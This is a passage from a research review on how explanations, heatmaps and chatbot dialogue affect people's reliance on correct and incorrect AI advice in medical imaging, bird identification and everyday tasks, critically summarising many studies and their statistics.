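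This large gain shows that people follow correct advice about images after a conversation, but it doesn't show whether they also follow wrong advice. The researchers chose a version of the AI that had classified every item correctly in advance tests and told it to persuade people of the truth, so someone who believed everything it wrote would have got a perfect score.

The second experiment in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) lasted a month and had 67 participants. Before it began, the researchers tested the AI on 55 items and removed the six it misclassified. This was sensible for a study of whether people learn from an AI that is right, but it removed the items that could have shown over-reliance. Anyone using the same system on unselected items would get wrong advice on about one in nine.

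Participants' accuracy improved by an average of 21% while they had the AI's help. Their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. If the conversations caused this decline, they would leave people less able to catch the AI's mistakes later. But everyone in the study talked to the AI, so boredom or harder items in the later sessions could also have caused it.

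Doctors have received wrong advice in conversations about scans. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, Kim, Wihl and colleagues (2025) asked six trainee radiologists to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 40 difficult brain scans. An arrow marked the abnormality in each scan. The trainees used ordinary internet search for half of the scans. For the other half, they could also question a chatbot that combined GPT-4 with web search. The chatbot did not receive the scans, so the trainees had to describe them in words.

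The right diagnosis was among the three in 61.4% of cases with the chatbot and 46.5% with internet search alone (p = 0.033). The trainees were no faster or more confident with the chatbot. Both groups could look things up, so this is better evidence that conversation helps than a comparison with no help would be. The benefit may depend on how people use the chatbot. In a follow-up, *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, trainees did significantly better with a chatbot than with internet search, but only after a ten-minute tutorial.

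The researchers could check the chatbot's replies for 113 cases:

| | Chatbot named the right diagnosis | Chatbot did not name it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trainee named it** | 60 | 10 |
| **Trainee did not name it** | 13 | 30 |

The trainees named the right diagnosis 82% of the time when the chatbot's suggestions included it, but only 25% of the time when they didn't. It is unclear how many of the 30 misses in the second group came from over-reliance, because the trainees hadn't recorded a diagnosis before using the chatbot. Some may have dropped the right diagnosis because the chatbot didn't mention it, and others may never have thought of it. The cases the chatbot got wrong were probably also harder for people. The chatbot listed between seven and eight possibilities per case on average, so even when the right one was among them, the trainees had to compare the candidates with the scan.

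Some of the bad advice began with the trainees, who gave the chatbot inaccurate information in 9.2% of cases. One described an abnormality inside the brain tissue as lying outside it, which led the chatbot towards the wrong diseases. The chatbot made false statements of its own in 11.5% of cases, mostly about how diseases look on scans. A vision-language model that receives the scan directly would not depend on the trainee's description in the same way. But a trainee who has misread the scan may still ask a misleading question about it, and would find it hard to notice a wrong answer.

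## Text, heatmaps and examples compared on image tasks

Chatbots reply mostly in text, so experiments that give people a single written reason, with no chance to reply, can show the effect of text separately from the effect of conversation. Several of these experiments use medical scans, skin photographs or pictures of birds, and compare text with heatmaps or example images. Most also include wrong advice.

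### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

The most complete comparison comes from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, they read a little about the patient, saw a single suggestion from an AI, such as "pneumonia", and answered whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

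Participants saw 20 of the X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both. The researchers rotated the X-rays among these four conditions and varied the order of the conditions. Participants believed they were working with four different AIs, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. A vision-language model trained on hospital radiology reports wrote the text explanations. It received the classifier's label along with the image, so it gave reasons for that label even when it was wrong.

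Across all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone (p < .05), and 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with both (p < .05). Each person saw about six wrong suggestions per condition, so on average they accepted about 0.4 more of them with text alone than with both.

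Kayser and colleagues conclude that text leads to over-reliance and that adding a heatmap reduces it. Their study gives good reason to prefer text with a heatmap to text alone, but weaker evidence that text is generally worse than no explanation. They report a significant increase in over-reliance, compared with no explanation, only when a wrong suggestion came with a fairly accurate text. People were 10.1% more likely to accept those suggestions.

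However, participants ranked the AI with text highest on average and the one with heatmaps lowest, below even the one without explanations. They also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose a system by asking its doctors would probably have chosen the AI with text, even though they were worst at catching its mistakes.

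### Four combinations of advice and explanation

An explanation can contain false information when the advice is right, and vice versa. Kayser and colleagues call the amount of clinically accurate information in an explanation its correctness, which is separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Three experienced radiologists scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7. The researchers split the explanations at the median score and by whether the advice was right, which gave four cases. The table shows an X-ray from the study for each case.

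| | Explanation more correct | Explanation less correct |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | *Convincing:* the AI correctly suggested pneumonia and explained it well. Participants were very accurate, especially with text. | *Confusing:* the AI correctly suggested aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs) but explained it badly. Participants did worse than with no explanation. |
| **AI wrong** | *Misleading:* the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung's air sacs, with a highly rated explanation. Participants tended to agree. | *Revealing:* the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), with a poor explanation. Participants spotted the error more often than with no explanation. |

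An explanation could score well for correctness even when the suggestion was wrong, because the radiologists scored how correctly it pointed out signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding. For example, a text could score well by accurately describing a hazy patch in the lung, even if it wrongly attributed the patch to bleeding.

In the convincing and revealing cases, people were most accurate with text and a heatmap together, scoring 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone, and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. In the confusing and misleading cases, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points (p < .05), and the combination lowered it by 3.9 points (p = .06).

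Whether an explanation was correct mattered less when people had only text. When the AI was right but its explanation was bad, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because they tended to accept the suggestion anyway. The same tendency made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Heatmaps gave people some help in deciding when to agree with the AI.

People's ratings support this account. When they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, presumably because they noticed a bright patch in an irrelevant place and took it as a warning. The researchers found no such pattern for text. People also did not spend more time on X-rays with incorrect explanations, so they do not seem to have stopped to investigate.

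Kayser and colleagues made so many comparisons that some differences would reach significance by chance. After they corrected for this, some effects were no longer significant, but text and a heatmap together still helped when the correctness of the explanation matched that of the advice. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so some of the over-reliance may be mistakes they would have made alone. This should not distort the comparisons between the four conditions, because each X-ray appeared equally often in all of them.

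### Birds and wrong explanations

Birds are convenient for such experiments because it is easier to find people with varying skill at identifying birds than at reading scans. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) used birds to compare several kinds of visual explanation. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) used them to study the effects of wrong explanations.

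The 136 participants first identified birds in photographs without the AI's help, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and decided again. Some participants got text explanations, and others got three similar photographs as examples. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations, in an assertive, neutral or unassertive tone. Because the researchers recorded the first answers, they could calculate RAIR and RSR, which was not possible in the X-ray study.

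Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly those who knew little about birds, according to a summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Some of these explanations did not match the photograph. If an explanation mentions a red breast that the bird doesn't have, an expert can discount it and still judge the label, but a beginner may not know whether to doubt the label, the explanation or her own reading of the photograph.

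The bird study sorted explanations into right and wrong, and only for correct advice. In their X-ray study, Kayser and colleagues also judged explanations for wrong advice, and they scored correctness on a scale. The bird study is therefore good evidence that a wrong explanation can undermine correct advice, but it does not show whether a correct explanation can make wrong advice more dangerous.

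*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a similar experiment in which people identified architectural styles with help from an AI and its text explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy while they had the AI's help and made them worse at the task when they later worked alone. A birdwatcher learning from an app could likewise pick up false rules from its explanations, even if the app always names the right bird.

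### Marked regions and typical examples

Example images are an alternative to both text and heatmaps. In a 2024 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States diagnosed eight chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Half of the explanations marked the relevant region with a box. The others showed a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a sentence saying that the AI had found the two images similar.

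When the AI's advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, the rates fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference well within chance. Boxes therefore helped physicians accept good advice, with no sign that they helped them reject bad advice. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Their ratings of the AI's usefulness did not differ significantly, so they seem not to have noticed how the boxes affected them.

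The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation caused over-reliance. It could also have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds, because each participant received only two wrong suggestions.

The boxes and heatmaps were made differently, which may explain why the results with boxes seem to contradict the finding that heatmaps help people catch mistakes. Kayser and colleagues used heatmaps computed from the classifier, which could highlight an irrelevant region when the label was wrong. In the experiment with boxes, radiologists made all the explanations by hand to imitate a capable AI. A carefully drawn box around a suspicious area gives the reader less reason to doubt a wrong label, much as in the misleading case.

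### Melanoma: trust and accuracy

Explanations can increase trust without improving decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) tested a classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The classifier first looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and suggests melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. Its explanation names the features in words and outlines them on the photograph. Because the suggestion depends on these features, the explanation is tied more closely to the decision than text that a separate model writes afterwards.

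In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed photographs first alone, then with the AI's suggestions, and finally with suggestions and explanations. The table gives the results that Chanda and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that the clinicians diagnosed correctly. The trust and confidence scores combine averages that the researchers reported separately for suggestions with higher and lower AI certainty.

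| | Alone | With suggestions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Trust in the AI's decision | – | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | – | 7.52 | 7.78 |

The AI's suggestions clearly improved accuracy, but adding explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.34). Explanations increased trust, confidence and agreement with the AI. Agreement with its wrong suggestions rose by 4.8 points (95% CI: −1.2 to 10.9), which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial increase in over-reliance.

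Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, but the average scores rose by only about 3.5%. The researchers probably averaged the percentage changes for each photograph, which exaggerates increases. For example, if trust goes from 4 to 8 for one photograph and from 8 to 4 for another, the average score stays the same, but the changes of +100% and −50% average to +25%.

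Even the smaller rise may not be entirely due to the explanations. Everyone had already considered each photograph once, with the suggestion alone, before seeing it again with an explanation. In the last phase, they also learned how certain the AI was. An experiment that varied the order and showed the AI's certainty in both phases could separate these influences.

A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), did find an improvement in accuracy. It tracked dermatologists' eye movements as they diagnosed 16 photographs with an improved version of the classifier. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the classifier's suggestions alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

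This is broadly consistent with the first study, where accuracy also rose slightly. But the dermatologists again saw the same photographs twice, always with explanations the second time. An improvement of 2.8 percentage points is about half a photograph out of 16, which a second look alone might produce. Their eyes paused on more points when they disagreed with the AI, both with explanations (22.7 pauses, against 16.7 when they agreed) and without (19.6 against 14.2). They evidently looked more closely when they disagreed, but these averages do not show whether the explanations made that inspection more effective.

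Other studies of medical images have also had mixed results on trust. Of the seven such studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Some of the positive results came from asking doctors whether explanations had increased their trust, which is weaker evidence than comparing trust ratings with and without explanations.

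### Radiographers who kept their own diagnosis

Experts may not change their minds at all. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 12 UK radiographers whose job includes writing diagnoses from X-rays. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, then learned whether the AI had classified the images as normal or abnormal.

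Radiographers reported that the AI would change their mind in only two of 216 cases. They answered that it might in another 35 and that it would not in the other 179. In 45.8% of the cases where radiographers had found something abnormal, the heatmap missed every area they had identified. It matched all the areas in only 22.2% of these cases.

Radiographers trusted the AI more when its heatmap matched their own view (a correlation of about 0.5), but their trust had almost no correlation with their willingness to change a diagnosis. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor predictor of whether they intended to change one.

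The study can't show whether the radiographers were right to stand firm or relied too little on the AI. The X-rays had no established diagnoses, so Rainey and colleagues treated the radiographers' most common answer as the truth. By that standard, the AI was wrong about four of the 30 sets, but the radiographers as a group could never be wrong. They also reported only what they would do, and might have acted differently with a real patient.

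### Correcting what the model detected

Some systems let people respond to an explanation without a conversation. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a concept bottleneck model, which first detects features with familiar names ("concepts") and then bases its label on them. For skin diseases, the concepts include "plaque" (a raised patch) and "scale" (flaking skin). If the model misses scale that a doctor can see, the doctor can correct it with a slider and see whether the label changes.

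Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each used the model to diagnose ten photographs, seven of which it had labelled correctly. Seven participants changed at least one concept. They made 93 changes in total, only 14 of which altered the model's label. The changes often made the list of concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the label. The model apparently weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did, so correcting a mistake that a doctor considered important might not change the label.

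When doctors changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original label 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% when they changed nothing. Furby and colleagues argue that corrections helped the doctors calibrate their trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But the doctors chose which photographs to correct, and probably chose ones where they already doubted the model. Doctors could also agree with the model 70% of the time without agreeing in the cases where it was right.

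Accuracy is the better test, and it hardly differed between doctors who made corrections (78.6%) and those who did not (78.0%). The half of the doctors who also saw heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time, against 75.0% for the rest. With six people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The researchers ran a larger experiment with 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played the card game blackjack. A model detected concepts in pictures of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and suggested a move. People made better moves when they could see the concepts, with accuracy rising from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one (p = 0.042 for both models together). It may have helped that people could check whether the model had added up the cards correctly.

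Changing the concepts brought no further significant improvement. Players who changed them appeared to agree with the model more often (86.7% of the time, against 77.1%), but much of that difference comes from how the researchers counted agreement. Players who changed a concept could match either the model's original suggestion or any later one, which gave them more chances to agree. Agreement with the original suggestion was almost the same whether players changed concepts (76.7%) or not (77.1%).

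These corrections are the closest thing to dialogue in this group of experiments, because the user acts and the model responds. They suggest that an interactive explanation must let users respond, and that their corrections must affect the label in a way that makes sense to them.

### Why the results differ

Expertise accounts for some of the variation. Incorrect explanations of birds harmed novices most, and experienced radiographers barely responded to the AI. In the first melanoma study, clinicians who rarely used a skin microscope became less accurate when they saw explanations, while those who regularly discussed the method with other specialists gained the most. But the overall correlation was weak (0.2), and the eye-tracking study found none (−0.08). In the experiment with boxes, radiologists benefited from them only when the AI's stated confidence was low, and other physicians only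 when it was high.

In *Imperfections of XAI*, a follow-up to the bird study, Morrison and her co-authors found that people's cognitive styles also affected how they made decisions with different kinds of explanation. An average for experts or novices can hide opposite effects within that group.

Another reason is that some explanations are easier to check against the image. A doctor can see at once that a bright patch on a heatmap lies outside the lungs. A sentence about "subtle changes at the base of the left lung" takes more work to check, because she has to find the place, decide whether the changes are there, and judge whether they support the diagnosis. Adding a heatmap to the text shows her where to look, which may be why the combination worked better than either alone.

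People who can see the image may still accept a wrong label if the categories are hard to tell apart. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds whose wrong labels people most often failed to reject. Twenty-one people accepted "western gull" for a California gull, and 17 accepted "common tern" for a Forster's tern. An explanation based on similar photographs is unlikely to help someone who can't see the difference between the two species, because photographs of the wrong one will also look similar.

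Heatmaps also don't help users catch some kinds of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. In its interviews, one kind of visual explanation helped doctors verify individual lesions. It did not help them check how the AI had used those lesions to decide the stage, so a doctor could confirm every highlighted lesion and still accept a wrong stage.

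Being able to check a particular spot can be very useful when the main risk is a false alarm. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% when the AI explained its predictions and 79.1% when it did not (p = 0.010). Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from the healthy ones. These figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy cases with explanations and 68% without. The explanations seem to have helped them dismiss false alarms without missing more disease.

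The form of a text also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of text in radiology. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news report on the experiment, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance. A list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use such lists themselves. Step-by-step reasoning may give the reader more places to notice a mistake. The over-reliance in Kayser and colleagues' study may therefore be partly due to its short, report-like texts rather than to language as such.

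The results also depend on how often the advice and the explanation are wrong together. If an AI's explanations get worse whenever its advice is wrong, people can use a bad explanation as a warning. If its explanations are equally good either way, they carry no warning. The X-ray results allow a rough estimate of how often the two must match for explanations to be worth showing. Let *m* be the share of cases in which they match, *g* the gain in accuracy when they do, and *h* the harm when they don't. The average effect on accuracy is then:

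*mg* − (1 − *m*)*h*

Explanations help overall if *m* is greater than *h* / (*g* + *h*). For text and a heatmap together, *g* was 6.3 points and *h* was 3.9, so the two need to match in more than 38% of cases. Elsewhere the paper puts the gain at 4.3 points, which would raise the threshold to 48%. For a heatmap alone, the reported differences imply a gain of 1.8 points and a harm of 4.9, so the threshold is about 73%. Text alone has no threshold, because people did slightly worse with it than with no explanation even when the two matched. These figures have wide margins of error, but they show how the same type of explanation could help with one AI and harm with another.

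The study doesn't show how often the correctness of an explanation matches that of the suggestion in ordinary use, because Kayser and colleagues chose X-rays to include a wide range of correctness scores. They found that wrong suggestions generally came with much less correct explanations, but this may change as vision-language models improve. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also give an accurate description of an image in support of the wrong label. More of its remaining mistakes would then come with misleading explanations, and people would find them harder to catch.

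## What interviews, surveys and conversation records show

Interviews, surveys and records of conversations show more than experiments do about whether people choose to ask for an explanation. In an experiment, researchers decide which explanation people see and usually pay them to look at it, while people in ordinary life have other things to do and may not ask for one. However, interviews, surveys and conversation records seldom show whether anyone made a better decision.

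### Who asks for dialogue

Some of the strongest demand for dialogue comes from specialists who already work with explanations. Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 26 of them for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research with diagnostic models, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP.

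When asked what else explanations needed, 24 of the 26 interviewees brought up some form of dialogue without prompting. Many imagined treating the model as a colleague they could ask to justify a decision. One called it "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation and not be able to follow up.

Dialogue appealed to participants partly because it was convenient. Twenty-four wanted a system that would spare them from writing commands to generate explanations, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them. A chatbot can do both. But 24 also wanted to know how accurate each explanation was, and dialogue alone can't provide that while researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote a sample conversation in which the system says it is "highly confident" in its reasons, but a user would have to take that on trust too.

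Only 11 of the specialists understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood how any other explanation method worked. Specialists therefore needed background knowledge too, as did the laypeople who asked whether a heatmap showed body heat.

These specialists described a tool they hoped for, so their preference is not evidence that dialogue would improve their decisions. In the loan experiment, people who had a chatbot resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's predictions. The sample of specialists also left out doctors and policy researchers who had tried explanations and given up on them.

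Clinicians with less experience of AI also like the idea of explanations. *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* (2025) reports a survey of about 50 clinicians in India and Thailand on systems that answer questions about medical images. Seventy percent valued an explanation that put the answer in context, but only 8.5% used AI tools regularly, so most were judging an idea rather than a familiar tool. The largest shares considered diagnostic recommendations (21.7%), image interpretation (17.4%) or integration with existing radiology systems (15.2%) the most important feature.

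### What birdwatchers wanted explanations for

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users' knowledge of both birds and AI ranged from almost none to expert.

On a questionnaire, the participants were curious about nearly every aspect of the app's AI. When interviewers asked what they would do to satisfy that curiosity, half said they would not go far out of their way, and one preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique". The questionnaire alone would have overestimated the demand for explanations.

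The participants were more interested in information they could use. Fourteen of the 20 said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, while seven said they would use them to decide when to believe the app. Most experiments treat explanations only as a way to help people decide whether to accept an answer. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to beginners, who might remember it.

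The researchers also showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. Half of the participants found the heatmaps too coarse, often saying that the maps just highlighted the bird. One asked of a highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" A heatmap can't answer that question, which a user could at least ask in a conversation. But 14 participants chose another static explanation as their favourite. It drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each to a similar part in other photographs. Nobody tried a dialogue, and the mock-ups did not show how Merlin actually identifies birds, so the interviews can't establish whether the explanations people liked would have helped them.

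A few users had already tested the app by trimming a recording or removing the location to see whether the answer changed. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people a similar option. Participants could edit a photograph of a bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, and watch the prediction and its explanation change. In other versions, they could hide less important details with a slider or move the cursor over the explanation to connect the bird's parts with their names.

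Participants preferred the version with names to a static explanation (p < .01), but half found the editing overwhelming. They could change six parts, which gave 64 possible birds, and in 61 of 72 trials they changed one part at a time and then changed it back. Editing helped six participants correct their misunderstanding of a static explanation, but participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. The explanations were mock-ups, and all the participants had academic or research affiliations.

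A chat offers far more than 64 possibilities. It may still be easier to use if the system suggests what to look at next, as many of the specialists wanted, but users would then have less control over which evidence they see.

### Trusting the app but checking the bird

*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) separately analysed what the same 20 Merlin users said about trust. Most trusted the app and thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten, but they did not accept every answer. They were more doubtful when the app named a bird that was rare in the area or one of the many small brown species that even experts confuse. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures or asked other birdwatchers. Four disregarded identifications they could not confirm.

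People can therefore have high trust in a system and still rely on it selectively, at least if they know enough to check its answers. Three participants who knew little about birds said they could not judge how accurate the app was. One said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect", but added that they didn't know enough to notice mistakes. Beginners like these are the least able to tell when an answer is wrong, although they have the most to learn from a conversation about a bird.

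Kim and colleagues did not watch anyone identify a bird, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. All the participants were active users, so the sample did not include anyone who had abandoned Merlin after a run of bad identifications.

### What doctors say about trust

Doctors give mixed answers when researchers ask whether explanations increase their trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed ten studies, including seven on imaging whose results were mixed in this way. Those seven measured quite different things, with one treating radiologists' confidence as a sign of trust, and their samples ranged from two physicians to 295. The largest, from Taiwan, found that physicians who considered an AI's results more explainable were more willing to trust and use it. This could mean that explanations build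 trust, or that doctors who like AI rate it highly on everything. Counting the positive results therefore does not show how much explanations change trust.

Trust can also stay the same when performance improves. In one of the seven studies, Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians advice on X-rays, with or without marks on the image explaining the advice. The marks made little difference to trust, but they made physicians who were not radiologists more accurate (p = .042).

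One of the studies that did not use images found the opposite problem. Its 41 medical practitioners accepted an AI's recommendations more readily when given explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same team, clinicians skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complicated or likely to delay a decision.

The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies, and none of the studies examined how much trust would be appropriate. The search ended in March 2023, so the review provides little evidence about doctors' trust in today's conversational systems.

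More recent interviews suggest that time may be a greater obstacle to dialogue than distrust is. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who had experience with AI. All 18 said speed would affect whether they used a system, 17 mentioned accuracy or reliability, and only nine mentioned transparency. Most did not want full technical detail. They compared AI to an MRI scanner, which they understood well enough to recognise when something had gone wrong.

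One radiologist said of an accurate but slow AI, "if it takes ten minutes per scan, you still wouldn't use it." Two said that even very high accuracy would not make up for a serious delay, though three would accept some delay if patients benefited. This is a problem for conversational explanations, which can be slow. In the loan experiment, people who used GPT-4 took nearly three times as long as people who saw only the predictions. A radiologist might discuss only the few scans that seem doubtful with the AI, but then the conversations would not help catch errors that look convincing.

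Fifteen of the radiologists stressed that a person must oversee the AI. Seven worried that radiologists would depend too much on a very accurate system, for instance when short of time. Chupetlovska and colleagues point out that heavy workloads make AI attractive but also make careful checking less likely. Most experiments on explanations leave out this pressure because their participants have no patients waiting.

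They also leave out reputation. Sixteen of the 18 said that the institution behind a system affected their trust, and ten said that colleagues' opinions did. Merlin's users trusted it partly because a respected bird laboratory had developed it. People may therefore form much of their trust in a system before they see any explanation.

These figures count how many radiologists mentioned a subject, so the nine who did not mention transparency may still care about it. The volunteers were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and they often mixed their experience of current tools with expectations of future ones. The interviews covered AI in radiology generally, not conversational explanations.

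### Questions people ask in daily life

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that used GPT-4o to describe their photographs and answer questions. Over two weeks, the participants made 551 diary entries and asked at least one follow-up question in 68% of them. They wanted details that the description had left out, or the exact words on a label. Some used the answers to identify medicines or check food for allergens. Participants were less likely to start a conversation in public, where others might overhear them.

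The app's follow-up answers were much less reliable than its initial descriptions. The descriptions scored an average of 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of the answers were wrong, and the app declined to answer another 10.8% of requests. When questions concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained an error. Many errors were hard to notice, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The questions may have been harder than describing a photograph. Even so, a good initial description was a poor guide to how far people could rely on later answers.

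Participants gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5. This doesn't show that they trusted it too much, because the rating can't be compared directly with the app's accuracy and doesn't show which wrong answers they acted on. They were all experienced users of similar apps and knew the researchers were recording them. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone who can't see a label would still struggle to notice the rest.

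### Signs of over-reliance

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looked for signs of over-reliance in what people did on screen. The study recruited 77 people from two universities to work with a GPT-4 chatbot on three tasks. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

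The researchers instructed the chatbot to make particular mistakes. For example, it ranked a box of matches third out of 15 items for use on the moon, although the correct ranking puts matches last. It altered 11 facts from the article and gave 20 false details about Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices. If participants questioned a mistake, the chatbot defended it.

For the article and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of these mistakes that ended up in a participant's work. For the survival task, they compared each participant's results with and without the chatbot. Software recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and an algorithm grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity. The researchers compared these groups with participants' over-reliance scores.

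| Task | Behaviour that went with more over-reliance | Behaviour that went with less |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copying and pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copying one to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Article and trip | No distinct pattern | Reading the task carefully at the start |
| Survival | Returning to the chatbot for each ranking | Reading its answer, then ranking the items independently |
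| Article | Scrolling quickly and pasting long passages | Editing specific words and sentences |
| Survival | Hesitating, questioning the chatbot, then accepting its answer | No distinct pattern |

Nine people showed the last pattern, which matters most for dialogue. They paused and then typed questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". The hopeful view of dialogue depends on people asking questions, which looks like careful thinking, but these people were asking the chatbot that had made the mistake.

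The study can't show that asking questions caused anyone to accept an error. Each person had only one over-reliance score per task, so the researchers could not link a question to a particular mistake. They also inferred hesitation from pauses and deleted text, with support from what participants wrote afterwards. The link between copying and over-reliance is partly a result of how over-reliance was measured, since anyone who pastes a whole answer also pastes its errors.

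The study's conditions also encouraged reliance. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and gave them 15 minutes per task so that they would need its help. Some may have copied its answers to save time, without believing them. A more honest chatbot might also have corrected itself when someone mentioned the lack of air. None of the tasks involved an image, so participants could not resolve doubts by looking at one.

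## Experiments in reducing over-reliance

A user who doubts a classifier's answer needs a way to check it without simply trusting the classifier. An explanation helps only if it makes such a check possible and the user bothers to carry it out.

### When an explanation is worth checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out, and the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

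Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the pair did not do better, and in the remaining three it did so even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The only three tests on image classification used heatmaps or example images, and Fok and Weld judged that none of these allowed verification. Two of the five successes used interactive explanations, but for multiple-choice questions rather than images. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, which makes the pattern less conclusive.

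Even when users can check an explanation, they can't always use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the user wants to know which is nearest. A correct route to one exit isn't enough, because the user also needs to see the routes to the other two. Similarly, to check an image label, the user needs to know whether the cat looks more like a Siamese than a Burmese, not just whether it resembles a Siamese.

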